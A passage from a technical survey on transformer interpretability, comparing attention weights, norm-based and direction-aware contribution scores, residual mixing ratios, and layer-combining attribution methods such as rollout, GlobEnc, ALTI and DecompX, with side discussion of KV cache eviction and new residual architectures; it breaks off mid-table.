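Norms have the lower error in all four comparisons. In the best layer of the input setting, they also beat the word-alignment program fast_align (an error of 28.4), but not GIZA++, another such program (21.0). The gap between norms and weights in that layer is 4.8 points, which is not huge given that the result for weights had a standard deviation of 3.7 across the five runs. The gap was wider in a second model with eight heads per layer instead of four (26.3 for norms and 38.7 for weights), although the results for weights varied even more there. The main reason for the gap seems to be the same cancellation as in BERT. The end-of-sentence token often gets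 the most attention, but its transformed vector is short.

The choice of layer matters much more than the choice between weights and norms. With norms, the error in the input setting is 25.0 in the best layer and 60.4 in an average one, and a user without human alignments doesn't know which layer is best. Choosing the layer with the largest average contribution matches the best layer's error in the input setting, but in the output setting it gives 83.0, twice the best layer's error. Early layers tend to match the word just read and later layers the next word, which probably explains part of the difference, but Kobayashi and colleagues left the question open.

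The experiment also provides little evidence about faithfulness, because human alignments show which words translate each other, and a model could in principle rely on other words when it translates.

### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues also tried to correct the weights using the vectors they multiply. Their method, effective attention, removes the part of the weights that can't affect the head's output. In the earlier example of two tokens that both hold the number 2, with weights 0.8 and 0.2, moving 0.3 of the weight from the first token to the second leaves the output unchanged. Effective attention subtracts this irrelevant part and gives each token 0.5. Norm-based analysis uses the weights as the model computed them, so it still ranks the first token higher.

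In general, the left null space of the matrix $T$ of transformed vectors contains every row of numbers $u$ with $uT = 0$, in other words every change to the weights that has no effect on the output. Effective attention is

$$A^{\perp} = A - P(A)$$

where $P$ projects each row of $A$ onto that null space. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, explain how to compute it with a singular value decomposition of the value matrix, a standard way of finding the directions that a matrix sends to zero. The computation needs a separate decomposition for each of BERT-base's 144 heads and for every text, so they suggest using only part of a dataset when speed matters.

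The resulting numbers can be negative or larger than 1, which *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) argues makes them hard to interpret. Brunner and colleagues considered keeping the usual constraints on the weights, but then the result would no longer cleanly separate what affects the output from what doesn't. They also suggest that the signs may carry useful information. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) narrows the original problem by counting only alternative weights that the head's computation could produce.

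Effective attention and norms both make the separator look less important than raw attention weights do. Brunner and colleagues found that the separator's peak in BERT's middle layers disappears once they remove the irrelevant part of the weights. Sun and Marasović fine-tuned BERT-base on five English language tasks and examined the attention of the classification token in the last layer. With effective attention, the separator no longer dominated in four of the five tasks, and punctuation also lost weight, but the classification token kept its weight. This contradicts the norm-based result, as well as a single example from Brunner and colleagues in which that token's weight vanished. The studies used different texts and models (Kobayashi and colleagues didn't fine-tune BERT), so the methods alone may not explain the disagreement.

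Norms are better than effective attention for ranking tokens. Effective attention removes only the weight that has no effect on the output, and doesn't account for how large the remaining effects are. Suppose two tokens have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and transformed vectors of lengths 0.01 and 2 that point in different directions. Any change to the weights would change the output, so effective attention stays at 0.8 and 0.2, even though the norms of the contributions are 0.008 and 0.4. Norms also differ from the raw weights in short texts, where effective attention usually matches them, and they need no decomposition.

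### What a length leaves out

Norm-based analysis ranks tokens by the length of the vector each one adds and ignores the vector's direction. If two tokens add (0.4, 0) and (−0.4, 0) and a third adds (0, 0.1), the first two cancel and the output is (0, 0.1), which is what the third token added. Norm-based analysis still ranks the third token last because its vector is the shortest.

Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, correct for this by measuring how far each token's vector points along the output:

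$$c_{i,j} = \frac{y_i \cdot \alpha_{i,j} f(x_j)}{\|y_i\|^2} = \alpha_{i,j}\, \frac{\|f(x_j)\|}{\|y_i\|}\, \cos(y_i, f(x_j))$$

These scores sum to 1 over the tokens, and a token whose contribution opposes the output gets a negative score. In the example, the third token gets 1 and the other two get 0. When there are several heads, Cunningham and Cirone use the output of the whole attention block as $y_i$.

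They tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, which are all decoder models that generate text from left to right. They set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero and measured how much worse the models predicted text. Attention weights gave the least faithful ranking, weights times norms did better, and the score that includes direction did best. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine between a token's vector and the output averaged only about 0.01, so a long vector often adds little in the output's direction. With each text's first token excluded, attention weight alone explained 45% of the variance in their score, weight times norm 58%, and weight times cosine 83%. The last comparison is partly circular because the cosine is a factor in the score, so the removal tests are better evidence that direction matters.

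The projection can also miss a token's effect. In the three-token example, the first token scores 0, but setting its vector to zero would move the output from (0, 0.1) to (−0.4, 0.1). The norm gives the size of this change correctly. So the norm is the better measure of how far the output would move without a token's vector, while the projection better shows which tokens make up the output as it is. Even a small movement can matter, since Llama-3.1-8B's predictions got steadily worse when Cunningham and Cirone shrank the first token's already short value vector.

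### Value norms in current language models

Differences in vector length also matter in models other than BERT. Bricken and Pehlevan (2021), in *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, found that tokens with little attention in GPT-2 can have very long value vectors. A weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 adds twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1. Bricken and Pehlevan also trained a version of GPT-2 that rescales all value vectors to length 1, and it learned about as well as the normal version. Rescaling would make attention weights easier to interpret, although the output projection can still change the lengths. In Llama-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Cirone found a correlation of −0.29 between attention weight and relative norm (both on a log scale), so weight and length also partly offset each other in that model.

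Interpretability researchers still use norms directly. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) scores whole attention heads by the average norm of their output, then sets a head's output to zero to check the head's causal effect.

But most of the recent work on value norms comes from engineering. A language model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and for long texts this cache takes up a lot of memory. Many methods save memory by ranking the tokens and deleting those that seem least important. *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator* (2024) multiplies a token's attention score by the norm of its value vector. On two 7-billion-parameter models, this beat attention alone on a varied set of 16 long-text tasks. Mai and Kim (2026), in *Reformulating KV Cache Eviction Problem for Long-Context LLM Inference*, use the norm after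 the output projection, as Kobayashi and colleagues do. With a small cache, Llama-3.1-8B scored 45.19 on LongBench with their method and 42.31 with SnapKV, which uses only attention. With the full cache, it scored 49.51. Their method also divides the cache differently between heads and layers, so we can't attribute the whole gain to norms.

*KVCompose* (2025) reports that value norms vary by a factor of nearly 100, but still uses attention alone, without the norms, as a reliable and simple criterion for its method.

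One reason for the mixed results may be that deleting a token, unlike setting its vector to zero, passes its weight on to the other tokens. Zhang, Gurses and colleagues (2026), in *DropKV*, rank tokens by the exact size of the resulting change. If $o_i$ is the head's average of the value vectors, deleting token $j$ changes it by

$$\frac{o_i - \alpha_{i,j} v_j}{1 - \alpha_{i,j}} - o_i = \frac{\alpha_{i,j}}{1 - \alpha_{i,j}}\,(o_i - v_j)$$

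The distance between the token's value vector and the average is what matters here. Even a token with a very long value vector makes no difference if the average is the same vector. This is why ranking tokens A and B by deletion in the earlier example reversed their order by contribution. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) uses the same reasoning but measures the change after the output projection.

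Zhang and colleagues compared several methods on RULER, a set of long-text tests, using inputs of 128,000 tokens and keeping only 5% of the cache.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnapKV (attention only) | 79.57 | 76.68 | 77.72 |
| CriticalKV (attention rescaled with value information) | 78.72 | 77.43 | 78.06 |
| DropKV (distance from the average) | 82.00 | 83.77 | 85.40 |
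| Full cache | 84.84 | 87.01 | 89.02 |

CriticalKV does about as well as attention alone, while DropKV recovers roughly half to two-thirds of what SnapKV loses. The methods differ in other ways too, but the results suggest that value vectors help most when the score matches the operation, in this case deletion. The results don't show that DropKV would best explain a single prediction.

Except for the removal tests, these scores stop at the attention output, so they don't show whether later layers use what a token has added. A long vector has no effect on the prediction if later layers don't use its direction, while a short one can have a large effect if they amplify it. *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression* (2026) tries to account for this by adding up the changes from all heads in a layer, then estimating how they affect the scores the model gives to each possible next token.

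## How much does a layer mix tokens, and how much does it leave unchanged?

Norm-based analysis can test rollout's residual weight of 0.5 if it covers the whole attention block, including the residual connection and layer normalization. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) extended the analysis to do this. By its measure, other tokens account for about a fifth of a position's new vector in BERT-base, whereas rollout assumes half.

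### Splitting the whole attention block

The attention output $y_i$ is already a sum with one vector per token, and the residual connection adds $x_i$, which belongs to token $i$. Layer normalization is harder to split because it divides by a standard deviation that depends on all the parts together. But once the full sum $u = x_i + y_i$ is known, its standard deviation is a single number, and the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. So each part $v$ of $u$ can go through the normalization separately:

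$$g_u(v) = \frac{v - \mu(v)}{\sigma(u)} \odot \gamma$$

The results add up to the block's exact output, apart from the learned shift $\beta$, which belongs to no token:

$$z_i = \underbrace{\sum_{j \neq i} g_u\Big(\sum_h \alpha_{i,j}^h f^h(x_j)\Big)}_{m_i} + \underbrace{g_u\Big(x_i + \sum_h \alpha_{i,i}^h f^h(x_i)\Big)}_{p_i} + \beta$$

Here $m_i$ is what the other tokens contribute and $p_i$ is what the position keeps of itself, through the residual connection and through attention to itself. The mixing ratio compares their lengths:

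$$r_i = \frac{\|m_i\|}{\|m_i\| + \|p_i\|}$$

Dividing by $\sigma(u)$ scales both vectors equally, so it cancels out of the ratio. Layer normalization can change the ratio only by subtracting the mean and by multiplying each entry by its own factor in $\gamma$. Suppose the position keeps (4, −4, 0, 0) and the other positions add (0, 0, 1, −1). The ratio is 20%. If $\gamma$ is (1, 1, 0.5, 0.5), it halves only the second vector, and the ratio falls to 11%.

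The split is exact given the attention weights and standard deviation the model computed. Both would change if a token were missing, so we can't use $m_i$ to predict what removing the other tokens would do. The split also ends before the feed-forward network.

### Five answers for the same model

Kobayashi and colleagues computed the ratio in five ways for every token at every layer of BERT-base, on 992 Wikipedia sequences with some tokens masked.

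| Measure | Mean | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 45.0% | 100.0% |
| Norms | 85.2% | 4.9% | 100.0% |
| Weights, with rollout's residual weight of 0.5 | 48.6% | 22.5% | 50.0% |
| Norms, with the residual connection | 22.3% | 2.0% | 65.7% |
| Norms, with the residual connection and normalization | 18.8% | 1.3% | 61.3% |

The first two measures leave out the residual connection, which makes it look as if BERT replaces nearly the whole vector in every layer. Rollout's figure is half of the first one because rollout halves all the attention weights. When the measure uses the lengths of the actual vectors for both what is mixed in and what is kept, the mean falls to 22.3%. At that ratio, the vector from the other tokens is 0.29 times as long as the vector the position keeps.

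A better constant would not solve the whole problem, because the mixing ratio varies a lot. Rollout's ratio can never exceed 50%, while the fullest measure ranges from 1.3% to 61.3%. The measured ratio tends to fall with depth (a rank correlation of −0.67 between layer and ratio). It also varies by token, and in the middle and later layers it was 19–30% for masked positions, compared with 15–20% for all tokens. This makes sense because BERT learns to fill masked positions from context, but at most other positions it only has to reproduce the word already there. Common words also take in more context than rare ones, although this pattern disappears or reverses in smaller BERT models.

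The mean varies little across datasets and training runs. It was between 18.3% and 18.8% on four datasets whose texts averaged from 21 to 122 tokens. In 25 BERT-base models trained from different random starting points, it was 17.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. It varies more with model size, as the next table shows. The table includes RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with a different training procedure, and the expansion rate, which estimates how much the value and output matrices lengthen or shorten a random input vector.

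| Model | Layers | Mixing ratio | Expansion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 2 | 37.3% | 1.86 |
| BERT-mini | 4 | 26.4% | 1.24 |
| BERT-small | 4 | 27.2% | 1.31 |
| BERT-medium | 8 | 18.7% | 0.87 |
| BERT-base | 12 | 18.8% | 0.88 |
| BERT-large | 24 | 14.9% | 0.80 |
| RoBERTa-base | 12 | 16.2% | 1.30 |
| RoBERTa-large | 24 | 19.7% | 0.94 |

BERT models with more layers mostly mix tokens less in each layer. A higher mixing ratio is plausible in a model with only two layers, because it has few chances to bring in context. In RoBERTa, however, the larger model mixes more.

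Kobayashi and colleagues give two reasons the attention output is so short in BERT-base: the matrices shrink the vectors, and the largest attention weights tend to fall on short vectors. The shrinking can't explain much. If the attention output were 0.88 times as long as the input and came entirely from other tokens, the ratio would still be about 47%. RoBERTa-base lengthens vectors on average, yet its ratio is 16.2%. The placement of the weights must therefore matter more, probably along with the averaging itself, since vectors that point in different directions partly cancel.

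The last step in the first table, from 22.3% to 18.8%, may not describe a whole layer accurately. In *GlobEnc*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) compared the two normalizations in each layer of a fine-tuned BERT-base. Entries of $\gamma$ that are extreme in the first normalization tend to be extreme in the opposite direction in the second, so the two partly cancel. Single-layer scores that included only the first normalization agreed much less with gradient-based scores than those that included both or neither. So 22.3% may be the better estimate for the whole layer, though both figures are far below 50%.

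### What the assumed weight does to a ranking

A wrong residual weight would be harmless if it changed all scores in the same proportion, but it can also change their order. Let $s$ be the share that each layer gives to attention, so that the residual weight is $1 - s$ and standard rollout has $s = 0.5$. For the earlier example with two layers and three tokens, the scores become

$$\text{a: } 0.3s + 0.42s^2, \qquad \text{b: } s - 0.88s^2, \qquad \text{c: } 1 - 1.3s + 0.46s^2$$

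| Attention share s | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no residual connection) | 0.720 | 0.120 | 0.160 |
| 0.5 (standard rollout) | 0.255 | 0.280 | 0.465 |
| 0.2 (close to BERT-base) | 0.077 | 0.165 | 0.758 |

Token a ranks above token b when $s$ is larger than about 0.54, and below it otherwise. Without a residual connection, a scores six times as high as b. When $s$ is 0.2, a scores less than half as high as b.

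The order changes because $s$ controls how much indirect paths count. The output position c attends strongly to b directly, but a gets most of its score through b, in two attention steps. The weight of a path with two attention steps is proportional to $s^2$, while that of a path with one attention step and one residual step is proportional to $s(1 - s)$. As $s$ gets smaller, paths with two attention steps lose weight faster. For very small $s$, rollout ranks the other tokens by the sum of the output position's own attention weights over all layers.

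Shares of 0.5 and 0.2 give the same order in this example, but with other attention weights they can give different orders. If c's weights in the second layer were 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 instead of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the order of a and b would reverse at a share of 0.36. Standard rollout, with a share of 0.5, would then rank a above b (0.295 against 0.235), while a share of 0.2 would rank b above a (0.134 against 0.107).

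The attention share is slightly larger than the mixing ratio because it includes a position's attention to itself. In BERT-base, this averages only 2.9% of the attention weight, so mixing ratios of 18.8% and 22.3% correspond to shares of about 0.19 and 0.23.

The difference grows with the number of layers. In a 12-layer model, the random walk takes an average of 6 attention steps when $s = 0.5$ and 2.4 when $s = 0.2$. The probability that it takes no attention steps, and so ends at the output position's own token, is 0.0002 when $s = 0.5$ and 0.07 when $s = 0.2$. Standard rollout therefore gives far more weight to long chains of attention than it would if $s$ were near 0.2. When Modarressi and colleagues replaced the fixed weight with measured ratios, rollout agreed better with gradient scores on all three of their datasets.

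### Does a low ratio mean little mixing?

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* criticizes the mixing ratio because the residual connection dominates it and carries a vector that is already mixed. For example, the vector "preserved" at position $i$ in layer 8 has already been through seven layers of mixing. The paper's own method, Value Zeroing, avoids comparing the preserved part with the mixed part. It sets one token's value vectors to zero, recomputes the layer's output and measures how much the output changes, with the residual connection the same in both versions.

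The objection is right about the model as a whole, because a BERT layer can leave most of a vector unchanged while the full stack mixes tokens thoroughly. If each of 12 layers kept 81.2% of the old vector and these shares could be multiplied, only 8% of the final vector would come from the position's own token by an unbroken path. But this doesn't justify the residual weight of 0.5. Rollout already accounts for earlier mixing, so the weight for each layer should reflect only the mixing added there. The same paper calls the equal weighting unjustified.

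A more serious problem with using the ratio as a residual weight is that it adds the other tokens' vectors together before measuring their length. Suppose a position keeps a vector of length 1, and 100 other tokens each add a vector of length 0.02, all at right angles to each other. Their sum has length 0.2, which gives a mixing ratio of 17%. But their separate lengths add up to 2, and by that count the position's own token provides only a third of the total. The 17% measures how far the vector moves, whereas adding the separate lengths counts everything the other tokens contribute, including any parts that would cancel.

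This may explain much of the gap between the mixing ratio and the gradient shares reported by Brunner and colleagues, who counted every other token separately and found that a position's own token had only a 30.6% share after BERT's first layer. The two measures would differ anyway, because gradients also include the feed-forward network and changes in the attention weights. The low mixing ratio is good evidence that BERT's layers change each vector only moderately, but it doesn't establish that 0.8 is the correct residual weight for ranking individual tokens.

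### Models that normalize before each block

All these measurements come from models that normalize after each residual sum. Kobayashi and colleagues left other arrangements to future work. In a model that normalizes before each block, the split is easier to write down because the block's output is $x_i$ plus the weighted transformed vectors, with normalization inside $f$, before the value matrix. The ratio directly compares the contributions from other tokens with everything the position has accumulated.

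That accumulated vector grows with depth. *Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026) explains that every block's output is added to the sum with a weight of 1, so each new output is a smaller part of the total, and later blocks have to learn larger outputs to keep their influence. If the embedding and all block outputs had the same length, the attention output in the first layer would make up 50% by length. In layer 24, after 46 other blocks, it would make up 2% if all the vectors pointed the same way, and 13% if they were all at right angles to each other. Real models counteract this by producing longer outputs in later layers, so the ratio has to be measured layer by layer rather than assumed to be rollout's 50% or BERT's 20%.

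Some architectures also multiply the block's output by learned factors before adding it. The Kimi Team compares several versions, including ReZero, which uses a single factor per block, $x + \lambda y$, and LayerScale, which uses one for each entry of the vector. The norm calculation has to include these factors. If $x$ and $y$ are equally long and $\lambda = 0.1$, the attention output provides 9% of the sum of the two lengths, which an attention map doesn't show. Highway networks use a gate $g$ that depends on the input, $(1 - g)x + gy$. The gate alone doesn't determine the attention output's share, because $x$ and $y$ can differ in length, even though the formula resembles rollout with a learned attention share.

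### Designs that replace the residual sum

Several recent language models no longer carry one running sum from layer to layer. Hyper-connections keep several parallel vectors, or streams, at each position. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, write the update as

$$X_{l+1} = H_l^{\text{res}} X_l + (H_l^{\text{post}})^{\top} F(H_l^{\text{pre}} X_l)$$

where the rows of $X_l$ are the streams (four in their experiments) and $F$ is the attention or feed-forward block. The model learns how to combine the streams into the block's input ($H^{\text{pre}}$), how to write the output back ($H^{\text{post}}$) and how to mix the old streams with each other ($H^{\text{res}}$). These matrices depend partly on the input, so they can differ from token to token.

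With a plain residual connection, old material passes through every layer with a factor of exactly 1. With hyper-connections, the factor is a product of learned matrices. In a model with 27 billion parameters, Xie and colleagues found that this product could amplify the streams by a factor of up to about 3,000. Their version, mHC, allows no negative entries in $H^{\text{res}}$ and makes every row and column sum to 1, so that each new stream starts as an average of the old ones. This cut the largest amplification to about 1.6, which is still above 1 because they compute the constraint only approximately. The models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) use mHC.

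Rollout therefore can't represent the residual connection with a single number. Its graph would need one node for every stream at every position, with edges from the learned matrices. In the original hyper-connections, the entries of these matrices can also be negative, so earlier content can cancel, which rollout's path weights can't represent.

Attention residuals, the Kimi Team's own proposal, remove the running sum. The input to block $l$ at a given position is a weighted average over the outputs of all earlier blocks at that position:

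$$h_l = \sum_{k=0}^{l-1} \omega_{k \to l}\, o_k, \qquad \omega_{k \to l} = \frac{\exp\big(w_l \cdot \mathrm{norm}(o_k)\big)}{\sum_{m=0}^{l-1} \exp\big(w_l \cdot \mathrm{norm}(o_m)\big)}$$

Here $o_0$ is the embedding, $o_k$ is the output of block $k$, and $w_l$ is a learned vector for each block. The depth weights $\omega$ sum to 1 and depend on the token, because the outputs do. In a trained 16-layer model, blocks usually gave the most weight to the output just before them. The embedding also kept a noticeable weight throughout, especially in the inputs to attention blocks, and a few blocks gave weight to much earlier layers.

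To save memory, a practical version sums the outputs within groups of blocks and applies the depth weights to the groups. The Kimi Team trained a 48-billion-parameter model this way, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another large model that does so with four layers per group.

These weights only choose between depths. As *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out, they have no bearing on where attention goes along the text. A rollout would have to combine them with the ordinary attention weights. If $P_k$ holds the token scores for the output of block $k$, and the diagonal matrix $\Omega_{k \to l}$ holds the depth weights of all positions, a direct adaptation is

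$$S_l = \sum_{k=0}^{l-1} \Omega_{k \to l} P_k, \qquad P_0 = I, \qquad P_l = \begin{cases} \bar{A}^{l} S_l & \text{for an attention block} \\ S_l & \text{for a feed-forward block} \end{cases}$$

All rows still sum to 1, and the weights now come from the model instead of being assumed, as they are in rollout. But vector length is a problem again, because the normalization in the formula affects only the depth weights, and the outputs are averaged at their full length.

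*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes another design, used in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, in which each position has four streams that never mix with each other. Each block adds its output to all four, scaled by a separate factor for each, and later blocks read the streams through learned gates. Because each stream is a sum of past outputs, the Qwen Team could split what a block reads into exact contributions from every earlier block. They found that one stream preserves early attention outputs across many layers, while the other three carry mostly local information.

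This is similar to the split for BERT, but it assigns contributions to blocks, not to input tokens. Assigning them to tokens would also require knowing how each layer mixes positions, and only one layer in four of this model has ordinary attention weights. The other three compress the preceding text into a recurrent state of fixed size, so they have no attention matrix for rollout to multiply.

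## Can per-layer norm scores be combined across the whole model?

A norm-based score covers one layer, so ranking the input tokens for a prediction requires combining the scores of all layers. The obvious way is to keep rollout's matrix product but replace the attention weights with norms. Modarressi and colleagues did this in 2022 with GlobEnc, and on BERT its rankings agreed far better with gradient scores than standard rollout's did. But a norm reduces each vector to a single number, so their product can't show when two contributions cancel. Later methods instead carry whole vectors from the input to the prediction.

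### Norms in the rollout product

GlobEnc starts from the exact split of the attention block. Let $t_{i,j}$ be the part of position $i$'s vector, after the first normalization, that comes from position $j$:

$$z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} t_{i,j} + \beta, \qquad t_{i,j} = g_u\Big(\sum_{h} \alpha_{i,j}^h f^h(x_j) + [i=j]\,x_i\Big)$$

The bracket $[i=j]$ is 1 for the position's own part and 0 for all others, so the residual connection goes to the position itself. GlobEnc also passes each part through the layer's second normalization, written $g_{u'}$, then takes the lengths and multiplies the layers' matrices:

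$$N_{i,j} = \|g_{u'}(t_{i,j})\|, \qquad R = N^{L} N^{L-1} \cdots N^{1}$$

The product needs no identity matrix because $t_{i,i}$ already includes the real residual connection. It leaves out the feed-forward network because the network's activation function isn't linear, so its output for a sum of parts is not the sum of its outputs for each part. The network affects the scores only through the standard deviation that the second normalization divides by.

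Modarressi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on SST-2, MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) and HateXplain (hate speech). They compared the classification token's row of $R$ with gradient-times-input scores. Each gradient score is the length of the entry-by-entry product of gradient and input, not their dot product, so it is never negative. The table shows the mean Spearman correlations.

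| Matrix multiplied across layers | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, residual weight 0.5 (standard rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, measured mixing ratios | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Norms, no residual connection | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Norms, residual weight 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Norms, actual residual connection | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
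| Same, plus first normalization | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| Same, plus both normalizations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

On SST-2, standard rollout's token rankings tend to have a slightly negative correlation with the reference rankings. Abnar and Zuidema found a weak positive correlation on this task, using DistilBERT and plain gradients. Replacing the fixed residual weight with measured mixing ratios raises the correlation by 0.43 when the matrices contain attention weights and by 0.25 when they contain norms. Switching from weights to norms raises it more, by 0.72 with the fixed residual weight and 0.54 with the measured ratios.

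Combining the layers is also necessary. GlobEnc's norms for the last layer alone reach a correlation of only 0.41 on SST-2, compared with 0.77 for the product across layers. Most of the improvement comes in the first few layers, after which the correlation levels off.

Gradient scores are only approximations, so GlobEnc's correlation of 0.77 with them doesn't establish that it is faithful. Its practical advantage over gradients is that it produces a full map for every layer faster. For 256 sentences, gradient maps between the hidden vectors took about two hours to compute, while all the weight- and norm-based maps took five seconds in total.

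### Two normalizations that undo each other

In the sixth row of the table, including the first normalization lowers the correlation on SST-2 from 0.73 to −0.21, even though this normalization is part of the model and its split into parts is exact. Including the second normalization as well raises the correlation to 0.77.

The cause seems to be the learned factors $\gamma$, which multiply each entry of a vector separately. Leaving out the rest of the layer, suppose token a contributes (2, 0) and token b contributes (0, 1), so a ranks first. If the first normalization has $\gamma = (0.2, 1)$, the vectors become (0.4, 0) and (0, 1), and b ranks first. A second normalization with $\gamma = (5, 1)$ restores the original vectors and their order. A method that stops between the two normalizations measures only the distorted lengths, and rollout multiplies this distortion over 12 layers.

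In BERT, too, the most extreme factors of the two normalizations tend to be opposed, though Modarressi and colleagues only conjecture that they cancel out. Including the first normalization alone also makes single-layer maps less accurate, so the problem arises before the maps are multiplied across layers. A more complete account of a layer can therefore give a worse ranking if it includes the first normalization but not the second.

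### Distance to the output instead of length

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, kept the matrix product but replaced the norm. Their method, ALTI, measures how close each part $t_{i,j}$ is to the attention block's full output $z_i$. It uses the Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between entries:

$$d_{i,j} = \|z_i - t_{i,j}\|_1, \qquad c_{i,j} = \frac{\max(0,\ \|z_i\|_1 - d_{i,j})}{\sum_{k} \max(0,\ \|z_i\|_1 - d_{i,k})}$$

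A part gets the highest score when it equals the whole output, at distance 0, and a score of 0 when it is at least as far from the output as the zero vector is. Each row of the matrix $C$ sums to 1, and multiplying the matrices from all layers gives the scores for the whole model, $C^L C^{L-1} \cdots C^1$.

The first reason for this choice is that two parts of equal length can point in different directions, so they can differ a lot in how much they account for the output. In BERT-type models, the output vectors of randomly chosen tokens point in similar directions, but the directions of the parts $t_{i,j}$ vary much more, especially in the first layers. In the earlier example with parts (0.4, 0), (−0.4, 0) and (0, 0.1), the output is (0, 0.1). ALTI gives the third token a score of 1 and the other two 0, whereas norms rank the third token last.

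The second reason is that a few entries of these vectors are far larger than the rest, and the ordinary norm squares every entry. In a vector with one entry of 10 and ten entries of 1, the large entry makes up 50% of the Manhattan length but 91% of the sum of squares. A norm-based ranking can therefore depend mostly on those few entries.

ALTI's comparison with the output seems to matter more than the type of distance it uses. On SST-2 with BERT, switching from Manhattan to Euclidean distance lowered ALTI's comprehensiveness only from 0.317 to 0.300, while GlobEnc scored 0.174. Manhattan distance helped more with RoBERTa than with BERT.

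ALTI includes only the first normalization, the step that ruined the norm-based product. Ferrando and colleagues found that adding the second made almost no difference, probably because ALTI compares each part with an output rescaled in the same way, whereas the norm-based product uses lengths without comparing them with anything.

ALTI's rankings also varied less than those of gradient methods across ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights. This consistency is reassuring but is weak evidence on its own, because a ranking that ignored the model completely would never vary.

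ALTI's score can also mislead. If the output is the number 1, a token that adds 1.5 gets the same raw score as one that adds 0.5, because both are 0.5 away from the output. Tokens that contribute against the output get 0, however large their contribution. The score Cunningham and Cirone proposed in 2026 for decoder models is based on the same argument about direction, but it keeps these tokens' negative values.

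### What multiplying scores loses

Multiplying norms can fail even when each layer's split is exact. Suppose every vector is a single number and token a has the value 1. In the first layer, positions p and q each copy a, so both hold 1. The output position holds 1 from token b. In the second layer, the output position adds 2 from p and −2 from q to its own value:

$$2 - 2 + 1 = 1$$

Token a arrives once as +2 and once as −2, so its net contribution is 0 and the output consists entirely of b. The norm matrices record both contributions as 2, so their product scores token a at $2 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot 1 = 4$ and token b at 1. Token a therefore gets 80% of the total despite cancelling out.

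ALTI gets this example right, because p and q are both too far from the output to score anything. But looking at direction within each layer doesn't help when the cancelling parts are hidden inside larger vectors. Suppose position p starts as token c, with the vector (2, 0), and takes in (0, 1) from token a. Position q starts as token d, also (2, 0), and takes in (0, −1) from a through a different head. The next layer adds the two positions:

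$$(2, 1) + (2, -1) = (4, 0)$$

Again nothing of a is left. In the second layer, p and q are equally long and equally close to the output, so each gets a share of one half. In the first layer, a's part is half as long as c's or d's and gets a share of one third, both by norms (rescaled to sum to 1) and by ALTI. The product gives a

$$\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac13 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac13 = \tfrac13,$$

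the same score as c and d. No better way of turning each layer's vectors into single scores can fully solve this. The second layer's score for p applies to everything p contains, and there is no record of which part of p the next layer kept.

### Carrying the vectors through the layers

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, solved this problem by not turning vectors into scores until the end. DecompX splits the vector at every position into one part for each input token, and passes these parts through the model:

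$$x_i^{l} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} x_{i \leftarrow k}^{l}$$

Here $x_{i \leftarrow k}^l$ is the part of position $i$ that comes from input token $k$. At the start, each position contains only its own token. With the attention weights held at the values the model computed, the attention block is linear, so it can process each token's part separately:

$$y_{i \leftarrow k} = \sum_{h} \sum_{j} \alpha_{i,j}^h\, x_{j \leftarrow k}\, W_V^h W_O^h$$

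The residual connection adds $x_{i \leftarrow k}$ to this, and each normalization splits as before. In the last example, the second layer would add a's parts (0, 1) and (0, −1) and get zero.

The feed-forward network needs an approximation. For one neuron, let $\zeta_k$ be what token $k$ adds to its input, $\zeta$ the total input and $\phi$ the activation function. DecompX replaces the curve $\phi$ with a straight line from the origin to the point the neuron actually reached, and gives token $k$

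$$\frac{\phi(\zeta)}{\zeta}\, \zeta_k.$$

The tokens' shares always add up to the neuron's true output, $\phi(\zeta)$. If the activation function sets negative inputs to zero, and two tokens add 3 and −2, the neuron outputs 1 and the tokens' shares are 3 and −2. But if they add 2 and −3, the total is negative, so the neuron outputs 0 and both shares are 0. Without the second token, the neuron would have output 2, but DecompX doesn't include this effect in the token's share. So even shares that add up exactly don't show what would happen if a token were removed.

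DecompX also divides the model's bias vectors among the tokens, in proportion to the absolute value of the dot product between the bias and each token's part. This makes the parts add up to the true total but hardly affects the ranking.

Finally, the classification token's parts go through the classifier, which gives each input token a positive or negative score for every class. The scores for a class add up to the model's score for that class before the softmax. The same word can therefore count for "positive" and against "negative", a distinction that rollout, GlobEnc and ALTI cannot show.

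To test the rankings, Modarressi and colleagues masked the highest-ranked tokens in BERT's input and measured how much the predicted class's probability fell. They averaged this drop over different numbers of masked tokens. In QNLI, the extra dataset, the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a neutral input to the real one.

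| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
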